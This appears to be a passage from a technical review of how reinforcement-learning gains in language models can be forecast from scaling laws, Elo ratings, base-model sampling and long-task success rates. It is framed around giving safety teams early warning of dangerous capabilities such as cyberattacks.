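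The approximation errors can be small compared with the noise in a benchmark. According to the main text, they are below one percentage point for ranges of p up to 0.30 wide. But in an appendix example where p runs from 0.65 to 0.95, the error could be as large as 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line. The line can therefore be the safer approximation even near the top of the curve, where one might expect the sigmoid to do better.

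Because p cannot exceed 1, every score in this theory eventually departs from the line and levels off. But a developer can't use the theory to predict when that will happen in a real run. It models one training problem instead of thousands, and it treats training time as equivalent to compute, although longer answers make each step use more compute. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) presents another theory, for a widely used RL algorithm called GRPO. It treats the plateau as a fixed point, a state that further training leaves unchanged, and derives it from the training dynamics instead of fitting it as a constant. If that approach worked on large runs, a developer could estimate a ceiling without waiting for the scores to flatten.

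### Bounded tests and unbounded abilities

A ceiling can come from the training or from the test. Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling of 0.61, which was far below a perfect score and rose when the same model could write longer answers. That ceiling therefore came from the combination of model, tasks and recipe rather than from the test. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly notes that a higher benchmark score may mean that the ceiling has risen, that training is approaching the old ceiling faster, or that the measurement has changed.

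The AIME trend has a different problem, which is that scores cannot exceed 100%. By Ord's figures, o3 scored about 88% and each tenfold increase in compute added about 15.5 points, so a straight line would reach 100% after roughly six times more compute. The gains must level off by then, even if the model keeps improving. OpenAI's o4-mini, released alongside o3, scored 99.5% on the 2025 exam when it could run Python code, which left almost no room to measure further improvement.

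The Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, has no upper limit. A player's rating is 400 × log10(γ), where γ is the player's strength, and a player of strength γ1 has an expected score of γ1 / (γ1 + γ2) against one of strength γ2. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength and an expected score of 91%. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that if the rating rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, strength grows as a power of compute.

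Suppose a model's strength grows as C^B, and it draws level with a fixed opponent at a compute of Cmid. Its expected score against that opponent is then

1 / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

which is the sigmoid law with a starting score of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The same progress therefore produces an endless straight line in Elo and a curve that levels off in win rate. If each doubling added 100 Elo points, the expected score would go from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%, with smaller gains each time although the rating was rising steadily. A sigmoid that levels off at 100% is thus compatible with unlimited growth in ability. One that levels off at 61% needs another explanation, such as a group of problems that the model isn't learning to solve.

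Steady Elo growth does occur in games. In 2021, Andy Jones found that the Elo of agents trained to play the board game Hex rose with the logarithm of training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that the coefficient was the same for every board size. The Elo scale has no upper limit, but an agent that plays perfectly can't improve further. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that strength may have no limit in games whose best strategy is unknown, depending on the game and on whether it allows draws.

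Developers can rate language models this way too. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a rating of 808 and o1 a rating of 1,673. Under the standard formula, o1's expected score against GPT-4o is more than 99%, so direct matches between them would reveal little about further improvement. Ratings against a large pool of human programmers can still measure further improvement.

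The pool has to include strong enough opponents, though. An expected score of 99.9% implies a rating about 400 points higher than one of 99%, but the difference is only nine points per thousand games. A model that wins every game has no finite rating. The same problem arises when researchers convert an exam score into an Elo-like scale by treating each question as an opponent. Near 100%, a few mistakes in the answer key can hide a large gain in ability, so measuring the gain requires harder questions.

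Elo also has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predicted results, so a rating can't be used to judge safety until someone establishes what a model at that level can do. A team that wants to know when a model could break into a well-defended network still has to link ratings to performance on real tasks of that kind. It will get the clearest warning from tasks where the dangerous score is near the middle of the range, because there each doubling of compute moves the score most and the line and the sigmoid differ least.

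## Can results on small models predict gains on larger ones?

The forecasts tested so far extrapolate from a training run that has already started. A developer that needs months to build protections must instead forecast a model it has not yet trained, and its main evidence is how smaller or earlier models responded to RL. Researchers have found regular trends across model sizes in both language models and game-playing agents. But forecast errors tend to grow just beyond the largest model or budget used to fit the trend, which is where a developer's next model will be.

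### What RL needs from the base model

RL can reinforce only what a model already does some of the time. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If a better base model solves it once in a hundred attempts, the chance rises to 15%, so RL has something to reinforce about nine times as often. The change from 0.1% to 1% would hardly show in the base model's average score, but it could determine whether the model learns to solve the problem within a given budget.

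*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested this dependence by starting RL from copies of a model saved early in pretraining. Copies with higher pass@k before RL (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) also had higher pass@k afterwards. The paper suggests pass@k as a test of whether RL will help that takes little compute. A safety team could do the same with dangerous tasks, giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each and counting the tasks it completes at least once, since one success in 256 attempts would barely change an average score.

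The base model also influences which problems RL fixes. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined problems that two base models solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. Independent RL runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. The best predictors of those gains were models that other people had already trained from that base, which a developer with a new base model doesn't have. Some of the improvement was less impressive than it looked, because one of the base models often failed to finish with a final answer and RL corrected this.

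RL can strengthen correct answers that a model rarely gives. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three moves, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move that the model already tended to choose. A near-zero score before RL is therefore weak evidence that a model will still fail after it.

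The content of pretraining matters as well as its amount. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the mix of pretraining data changed which behaviors RL amplified. Two base models with the same pretraining loss could therefore respond differently to the same RL run, which limits any forecast based on loss alone.

### From 32 billion parameters to 72 billion

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test across model sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5, a family of seven language models that share one architecture and range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each configuration three times.

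Their "test loss" is not the pretraining loss. It is the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong, so a test loss of 0.40 means a pass rate of 60%. They fitted it with

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

where L is the test loss, N is the number of parameters, and X is either the RL compute or the amount of training data. E(N) sets the height of the line for each model size. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model of that size learns, and it follows

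k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N)

The slope approaches a maximum, Kmax, as models get much larger, and a model with N0 parameters has half that slope. A fit to the early training steps of all seven sizes of base model gives a Kmax of 0.135 and an N0 of 13.1 billion. The table shows what these values imply, along with the pass rates Tan and colleagues measured after RL.

| Parameters | Slope k(N) | Cut in test loss per doubling of compute | Pass rate after RL |
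|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 0.3% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 3.2% | 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 4.7% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 6.4% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 7.6% | 60.7% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 8.9% | – |

To test the law, Tan and colleagues fitted it to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. Their constants give a slope of 0.122, compared with 0.114 when the fit includes the larger model's early steps. The difference is small in practice. If a model starts with a test loss of 0.70 and its compute rises a hundredfold, the two slopes give losses of 0.40 and 0.41. That gap of about 1.5 points is similar to the variation between repeated runs of the largest model. For the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, both methods give a slope of 0.103.

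This is good evidence that forecasters can predict the rate of improvement from smaller models, at least over a little more than a doubling in size. However, Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), so a forecaster needs at least one measurement from the larger model to know how high to place its line. At the slope of 0.114, lowering test loss from 0.55 to 0.50 takes 1.2 doublings of compute. An error of 0.05 in the line's height would therefore put the danger level more than a doubling too late (if the line is too high) or too early (if it is too low).

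The results allow a rough test of a simple forecast of the final pass rate. A straight line through the pass rates at 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of model size, gives 62.8% for the 72-billion-parameter base model, two points above the actual result. For the instruction-tuned models, the same method gives 69.0%, compared with an actual 61.7%. Both forecasts are too high, which is the safer direction for early warning, but a seven-point error could trigger costly preparations months or years too early, depending on how fast compute is growing.

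k(N) levels off, so larger models learn more efficiently, but by shrinking amounts. The slope doubles between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, rises by about a fifth between 32 billion and 72 billion, and can rise by less than a further fifth at any larger size. If this held at the frontier, a forecaster could put an upper limit on how quickly any larger model of the family would improve with the same recipe. That limit would not apply to the larger model's starting score.

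The limit itself is uncertain, though. For the instruction-tuned models, the fit to smaller sizes gives a Kmax of 0.144 and the fit to early steps gives 0.128. The two curves meet at 72 billion parameters but differ by about 11% at 720 billion. Tan and colleagues had no larger Qwen2.5 model to check against.

Results on small models can also mislead a forecaster about which of two larger models will be ahead at equal compute. Among the smaller sizes, the larger of two models was ahead from the start. But the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each training step uses less compute on a smaller model, so the same amount of compute allows more steps.

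The law also has no ceiling short of a perfect score, because L keeps shrinking towards zero as compute grows. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try an alternative in which test loss follows an S-shaped curve down to a floor. One of its parameters is the largest reduction in test loss that RL can bring to a model of a given size. Fits to the first 30% of each base model's run put this reduction at 0.07 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.19 for 7 billion, 0.25 for 14 billion and 0.33 for 32 billion. Extending that rise would give about 0.40 at 72 billion, but the fitted value is 0.31. When Tan and colleagues applied the alternative law to the largest model, they took this parameter and one other from that model's own run, so they did not test whether small models can predict the total gain available to a larger one.

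### A law that starts from pretraining loss

Model size is a crude description of a base model, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the pretraining loss instead. The researchers worked mainly with chess, where it was practical to vary every stage of training. They pretrained small language models on human games written as move sequences, then fine-tuned them on reasoning examples, each a set of possible continuations followed by the best one. Finally, they trained the models by RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

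They fitted their law to 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million parameters:

R = f(Lpt) + g(N, T) × log10(CRL / Cref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, Lpt is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, CRL is the RL compute, and Cref is a reference amount of 10^20 operations. The function f gives the score at the reference compute, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Tenfold more pretraining text adds roughly 1.7 percentage points to that gain, which is more than a tenfold larger model adds.

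The score at the reference compute rises steeply as the loss falls:

f(Lpt) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × Lpt)

The formula gives a score after RL of 14% for a base model with a loss of 0.55 and 24% for one with a loss of 0.50. A separate, looser fit puts their scores before RL at about 6% and 10%. The better base model's lead therefore grows from about four points to ten. A forecaster who added the old model's gain to the new model's starting score would predict about 18%, six points too low. This matters at the frontier because the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster in early 2026.

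The ceiling also varies with pretraining. The researchers could estimate it only for the 20-million-parameter models, because no others came close to leveling off. Across ten of these models, which had the same architecture but different amounts of pretraining, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. Finding the ceilings of the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run.

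To check the law, the researchers removed one run at a time, refitted the law to the other 35, and predicted the missing curve. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss and 1.0 when they used the measured value. A developer can measure a base model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, so it can use the more accurate method before RL begins.

These errors are small partly because some scores changed little during RL. The median R-squared within a run was 0.65 with the measured loss but −0.86 when the loss had to be predicted, so a flat line at the run's own average would have fitted better than that forecast. The law is therefore better at predicting a run's approximate score than how that score will rise during training.

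A harder check is to leave out every run of one model size and predict the results from the other sizes. The errors were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models. Only the last case resembles a forecast for a larger model, and those models were just 3.4 times the size of the next largest. The paper treats 4.8 points as the minimum error for still larger models. In the hypothetical example where each doubling of compute added four points, a 4.8-point error would shift the expected date of danger by more than the time compute takes to double.

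The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rises from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. At small budgets, further pretraining helps more because RL can't improve a weakly pretrained model much. As the budget grows, further pretraining adds less. If a developer's total budget grew tenfold while the RL share rose from 20% to 28%, its RL compute would grow fourteenfold, so a forecast based on total compute would understate how quickly RL is growing. However, scores change little near the best split, so a developer could choose a somewhat different one and do almost as well.

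The law predicts impossible scores if extended far enough. If a model scores 40% at the reference compute and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase, the law predicts a score above 100% beyond a million times the reference compute, and below zero at less than a ten-thousandth of it. The researchers had to impose a floor to keep predictions from falling below the model's score before RL. They also fitted the law on puzzles of intermediate difficulty because the larger models were already leveling off on the easiest ones.

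Chess also differs from the tasks that concern safety teams. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle has one correct solution, and the largest model has a billion parameters. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on mathematics with a language model of about a billion parameters, using 14 copies pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Copies with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the link between pretraining and RL in ordinary language, but all 14 copies were the same size, so the experiment does not test whether results on small models predict gains on larger ones.

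### Game-playing agents at a hundred times the compute

Experiments on games cost less and can cover a wider range of compute. In 2023, after Andy Jones's work on Hex, Jacob Hilton and colleagues rated agents in single-player games by the least compute needed to match their reward. This measure gave smoother curves, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it cannot predict how well an agent will perform with a given amount of compute.

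Zheng and colleagues trained agents to play Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. At each compute budget, they tried several model sizes, with ten runs of each, and estimated the best achievable result. They rated the agents on the Elo scale by comparing their scores on the same set of game levels, counting the higher score as a win. Using budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 operations, they fitted a straight line to these ratings against the logarithm of compute. They tested the line at 10 and 100 times the largest of those budgets.

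| Game | Extrapolation factor | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax | 10 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Starpilot | 100 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 100 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The errors at 10 times the compute correspond to about six percentage points in the expected share of wins. At 100 times, both forecasts are about 80 Elo points too high, or 11 percentage points. These extrapolations are much longer than the two- or threefold ones in the tests on language models, but the forecasts remained useful.

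However, the gains may have started to slow. Between 10 and 100 times the compute, agents of the recommended size gained 210 points in Starpilot, where the lines predicted 241, and 123 in Craftax, where they predicted 224. The Craftax gain was therefore just over half of what was predicted. The overall error of 80 points partly hides this shortfall because the agents had done better than predicted at 10 times the compute.

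Elo ratings extrapolated better than average game scores because they depend on which agent does better, not on how many points the game awards. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit the average scores even at the budgets used for fitting.

Zheng and colleagues also predicted the best model size. At 10 times the compute, the prediction was only 3% too large in Craftax. It was 31% too large in Starpilot, although this lowered the agent's rating by only about eight Elo points. But the best size in Craftax did not grow steadily at smaller budgets. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 and 10^15 operations, but worse at 3 × 10^14.

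Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were replacing one skill with another. In Craftax, an agent first learns to fight enemies, which earns rewards. Later it learns to enter the dungeon, which earns more. The first dungeon door is always open, so the agent no longer needs to fight before entering. It can reuse the capacity it had devoted to fighting, so a larger network helps little during the switch. A smaller network trains on more of the game with the same compute and overtakes the larger one.

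The Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate exclude the 10^14 budget because of this reversal. That was reasonable for finding a trend at larger budgets, but a forecaster facing a new task would not know whether another reversal would occur as budgets grew. The risk is greatest for agents that must learn several skills in sequence, as many dangerous computer tasks would require.

### Checks across model families

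No study described here has fitted a law to one family of language models and then used the same constants to predict the gains from RL in another. Tan and colleagues came closest, with a second set of experiments on Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same equations fitted these models with an R-squared above 0.99, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the law does not depend on architecture.

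Their results support the narrower conclusion that the form of the law carries over from one model family to another but its constants do not. The constant Kmax for compute was between 0.07 and 0.09 for Llama, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. At about 70 billion parameters, each doubling of compute cut the test loss by about 5% for Llama and 7% for Qwen. A developer who applied the Qwen constants to Llama would have overestimated the rate of improvement by about a third, and one who applied the Llama constants to Qwen would have underestimated it.

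The high R-squared is also weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the variation in test loss is between model sizes, and the law sets the height of each size's curve separately, so it can fit that variation without predicting it. The slope for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is a harder test. The constants from the fit across sizes imply a slope of 0.066, and those from early training steps imply 0.077. In this case the forecast from smaller models was about 14% too low, which is the more dangerous direction for early warning.

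Other studies have similar gaps. The chess models and the billion-parameter mathematics model came from different families, but the researchers fitted the law to each separately. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for Scout to Scout's own early results, not to those of their 8-billion-parameter model. Studies also count compute differently. Tan and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each token, while the chess study uses ten because it includes the compute for generating the attempts and comparing the model with its starting point. A constant difference like this shifts the line without changing its slope, so a forecaster who combined the two studies without converting the units would put the line in the wrong place.

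Prediction across model families is possible in a related setting, the general scaling of language models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many openly available models to forecast how their accuracy would change with further training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped scaling law, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data. However, it does not forecast gains from RL, and it needs the early part of the new model's accuracy curve. A developer would need a large collection of RL runs on different base models to build an equivalent for RL, and most of the largest runs are private.

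## Does a rising training score mean that other capabilities are rising?

Khatri et al. and Tan et al. checked their forecasts on problems from the same collections as the training problems. A safety team wants to know about other tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make a pathogen or doing AI research. A rising mathematics score is weak evidence about these tasks, because the same training can raise or lower a model's other scores. Even a test of the right ability can give late warning if small, steady improvements suddenly add up to success on a long task.

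### Transfer to other tasks

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* used RL to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of them, one model improved and the other got worse. The table gives some of the scores before and after RL, in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
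| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| WildGuardTest | Correct refusals | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the two models had different prior training. Qwen was a base model, so RL may also have taught it to answer in the expected form. Gemma, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, gained much less in mathematics. But a developer moving to a new base model faces the same mixture of causes and can't easily separate them in advance.

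A model's score can also fall even though it still has the ability being tested. In one ToolUse problem, the model should make a single tool call to request facts about axolotls. Before RL, Qwen made the call correctly. After RL, it made the same call but then simulated further interaction and repeated the call, so it got no credit. A program that stopped the model after its first call would have recovered the right answer.

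The paper explains these mixed results with the theory described earlier, in which a model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. When a model trains on one problem, the odds of choosing a strategy on a second problem also change:

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

Here c measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal representation. If c is 0.5 and training makes the odds of the model choosing a strategy 100 times higher on the first problem, the odds on the second become 10 times higher. If the strategy works on the second problem, a model that used to choose it there 10% of the time now chooses it 53% of the time. But if the strategy fails there, a model that used to choose a working alternative half the time now chooses that alternative only 9% of the time. To predict the effect on the second problem, a forecaster would need to know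 how similar the problems are and which strategies work on the second.

The extended Qwen runs described earlier also matched their forecasts less consistently in coding and planning than in mathematics. Most tests of dangerous capabilities would resemble the training problems even less than coding and planning tasks do.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Gains on other tasks would be easier to anticipate if RL only made a model more reliable at things its base model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for this view after comparing base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva,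 a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

With enough attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had reached the answer through sound reasoning at least once. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every unit test by guessing. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, would produce new abilities.

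*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu et al., 2025) reported that prolonged training expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that RL can widen or narrow that range. On AIME 2024, RL raised Qwen's pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered its pass@1024 from 90% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell, so the average score, pass@1, did not show whether the range of solvable problems was growing or shrinking.

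The AIME decline is only weak evidence that the model lost abilities. It came from just two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. A model that never solves a problem in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.29% on it.

Both effects can occur without any new strategy. If RL raises the model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to almost 100%. This would look like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. If RL makes a rare strategy even rarer, problems that require it can disappear from the solved list.

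The researchers also classified the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers used. These strategies may not have been new, because a base model that uses a strategy 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not using it in 16 answers.

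The case for new abilities may be stronger for agents, which act over many turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't and missed one that the base model solved, but chance alone would produce such a split fairly often. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it solved three that the base model didn't and missed three that the base model solved.

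Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions about the same probabilities as its own, but gave the agent's complete sequences of actions much lower probabilities than the trained agent did. An agent can therefore learn to complete a task that its base model almost never completes, even if the base model could already produce each action.

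### What heavy sampling can reveal in advance

Giving a base model many attempts at each dangerous task, as suggested earlier, works best as an early warning if RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. If RL often adds new abilities, repeated failure by the base model is much less reassuring. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and Zhai and colleagues report how many of the problems solved after RL were ones the base model had already solved at least once.

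| Test and training | Attempts per problem | Solved after RL | Already solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 25 of 30 | 25 of the 25 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 25 of 30 | 23 of the 25 |
| CodeContests, Qwen, mathematics and coding | 1,024 | 228 of 377 | 216 of the 228 |
| Two-step search questions, search training | 64 | 81 of 100 | 76 of the 81 |
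| BoxNet, Qwen, mathematics | 1,024 | 51% | At most two-thirds of these |

Heavy sampling would have warned of at least 92% of the solved problems in the first four tests, but it would have missed at least a third of those in BoxNet. The BoxNet result is more worrying for early warning because the base model rarely succeeds there, as it would on a dangerous task that current models almost never complete.

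A success is also a poor predictor of how reliable the model will become, though an occasional success is still a reason to investigate. On one CodeContests problem, the base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after RL every program it wrote was too slow. On another, the model had no successes before RL and 74 after.

Heavy sampling can still improve a forecast of the average score, because a score based on single attempts can be misleading. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared five ways of preparing a model for RL. The version with the lowest score before RL, 27.5%, had the highest afterwards, 61.1%. The other four started between 45.9% and 48.8% and gained 3.3 to 10.3 points.

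Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether pass@64 before RL predicts results after RL better than pass@1 does. They trained Llama and Mistral models on different sets of worked mathematics solutions, then applied RL. They fitted a line to half of the results and used it to predict the other half. Pass@1 gave an R-squared of 0.58 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, while pass@64 gave 0.92 and 0.98. When they instead varied the amount of training on one collection of solutions, pass@64 gave only 0.57 for Mistral. The method needs some completed RL runs to fit the line, and they tested it only in mathematics, on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

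The base model also needs a token limit high enough to finish its answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divided the gains in physics and mathematics into those from finishing within the token limit, those from answering more reliably, and those from solving problems that the base model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts. Finishing accounted for 82% of the change where the base model often ran out of tokens. Where it had enough, the gain came mainly from reliability, and the trained model rarely solved problems the base model could not. A safety team could therefore anticipate some of the gains just by raising the base model's token limit.

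Rare successes take many attempts to observe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a team needs about 3/p attempts, where p is the success rate, or 3,000 attempts if the model succeeds once in a thousand. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from far fewer attempts and use more of them on harder problems. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted undesirable behavior, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. Both methods forecast the results of sampling an existing model more, so a developer would still have to work out what further RL would change. Both also need a way to recognize success, which is harder for a laboratory protocol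 than for a computer program.

### How steady gains become sudden success

A smooth improvement on individual steps can produce an abrupt improvement on long tasks. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right and has an independent chance p of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing the task is then p^50. In the table, each doubling of RL compute adds three percentage points to p.

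| RL compute | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 93% | 2.7% |
| 4 times | 96% | 13.0% |
| 8 times | 99% | 60.5% |

A forecaster who extended a line through the first two task scores would predict about 7% at eight times the compute, when the actual score would be 60%. Forecasting the success rate per step would work better, but predicting 98% instead of 99% would still put the task score at 36%, 24 points too low.

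Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how many steps a system can complete with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% chance of success, H is about 7 steps when p is 90% and 69 steps when p is 99%. The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

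Real models break all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, but its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100.

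Learning to recover from mistakes can also produce a sudden gain. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors would do as well as one that gets 99% right the first time. In tests of a 4-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues found that RL improved recovery more than it improved individual actions. When the trained model and the base model started from the same situation, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model's advantage also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when agents had fewer turns, so a safety test with a tight limit on turns could miss the gain.

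On a benchmark that mixes many tasks, the average score usually rises less abruptly than in the 50-step example. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord calculated that if the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long, so success declined more gradually with task length than Ord's model implies.

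This pattern does not prove that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that it can also arise when the risk is constant, or even rising, within every task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. A team concerned about one attack could therefore see a much sharper jump than in the benchmark average.

Partial credit helps because it shows progress before the first complete success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Its Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A team that counted only complete attacks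 would have seen no progress before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average.

The average doesn't show whether one difficult stage is blocking the rest. A team can check by starting the model at different stages of the attack, with the earlier ones already done, and measuring its success from each. If the stages are independent, multiplying their success rates gives an estimate for the whole attack. But scoring each action in isolation could be misleading. In Zhu and colleagues' coding run, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 while the score for individual steps fell by 0.097. Partial credit should therefore measure progress through the task, including recovery from mistakes.

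### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) contains the published forecasts closest to what a safety team needs. It forecasts scores in software development, cybersecurity and AI research by using a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, then using the rating to predict its score on each benchmark. The paper tests its methods on 38 earlier models, but that test uses a leaderboard of general language tests. Because the forecasts start from release dates rather than RL compute, they can't be used to estimate how much a particular RL run will raise a model's scores.

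*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does connect a measurement of base models to their results after RL, in the neighboring field of health advice. The researchers scored three base models on how well they told better answers from worse ones, then trained them by RL on HealthBench, a set of health questions. The models' final ranking broadly matched their earlier scores. With only three models, this is weak evidence even for predicting the order, and it doesn't show how large the error would be in forecasting the final scores themselves.

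Cyber forecasts have relied on trends over time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. The narrow range had therefore greatly understated the uncertainty.

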